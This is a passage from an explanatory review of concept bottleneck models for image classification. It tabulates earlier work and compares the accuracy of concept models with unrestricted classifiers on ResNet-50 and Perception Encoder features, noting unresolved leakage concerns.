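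| Questions about birds, 2010 | Choosing which concept to ask about | Predicted concepts that a user could replace | Cited in 2022 by the interactive models |
| Nameable attributes, 2011–2012 | A search for useful concepts with names | Names without human workers | 2012 version cited in 2020 |
| Decorrelated attributes, 2014 | Checks on which evidence a concept uses | Systematic tests with covered regions | Resemblance |
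| Retinal tissue maps, 2018 | Training the two steps in sequence | Concepts that are quick to correct | Cited in 2020 |
| Descriptions in text, 2018 | Captions as the bottleneck | Systematic tests of edits | Cited in 2020, but not by the 2026 caption models |
| Street-scene concepts, 2019 | A concept layer in an existing network | Replacement of wrong scores with true ones | Cited in 2020 |

The work on random words also resembles earlier research. The classemes paper and Parikh and Grauman's work had both examined how much a classifier's usefulness depends on its name, but Tapli and colleagues cite neither.

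### The accuracy gap in 2026

How much accuracy a concept layer loses now depends heavily on the network beneath it. Tapli and colleagues compared their concept models with unrestricted linear classifiers on the same image features, and trained each concept model partly to imitate the unrestricted classifier. ResNet-50 is an older network, and Perception Encoder is a recent, much stronger one.

| Pictures | Image features | Concept model | Unrestricted classifier |
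|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ImageNet categories | ResNet-50 | 85.5% | 91.3% |
| 100 ImageNet categories | Perception Encoder | 96.1% | 96.6% |
| 365 kinds of place | ResNet-50 | 35.4% | 47.3% |

The first two rows also use different vision-language models to score the concepts, which explains part of the improvement. With ResNet-50 features, changing only the vision-language model raised the concept model's accuracy to 90.1 per cent.

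The best concept models are now almost as accurate as unrestricted ones on familiar objects, but on places the gap was 12 points with the older network. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled out leakage in the models trained by imitation. When Saralajew and colleagues restricted how extra information could enter the bird concepts, species accuracy was 43 per cent, about 40 points below the standard network of 2020. Some of that loss occurred because the detectors covered too little of the bird to identify its shape or pattern.
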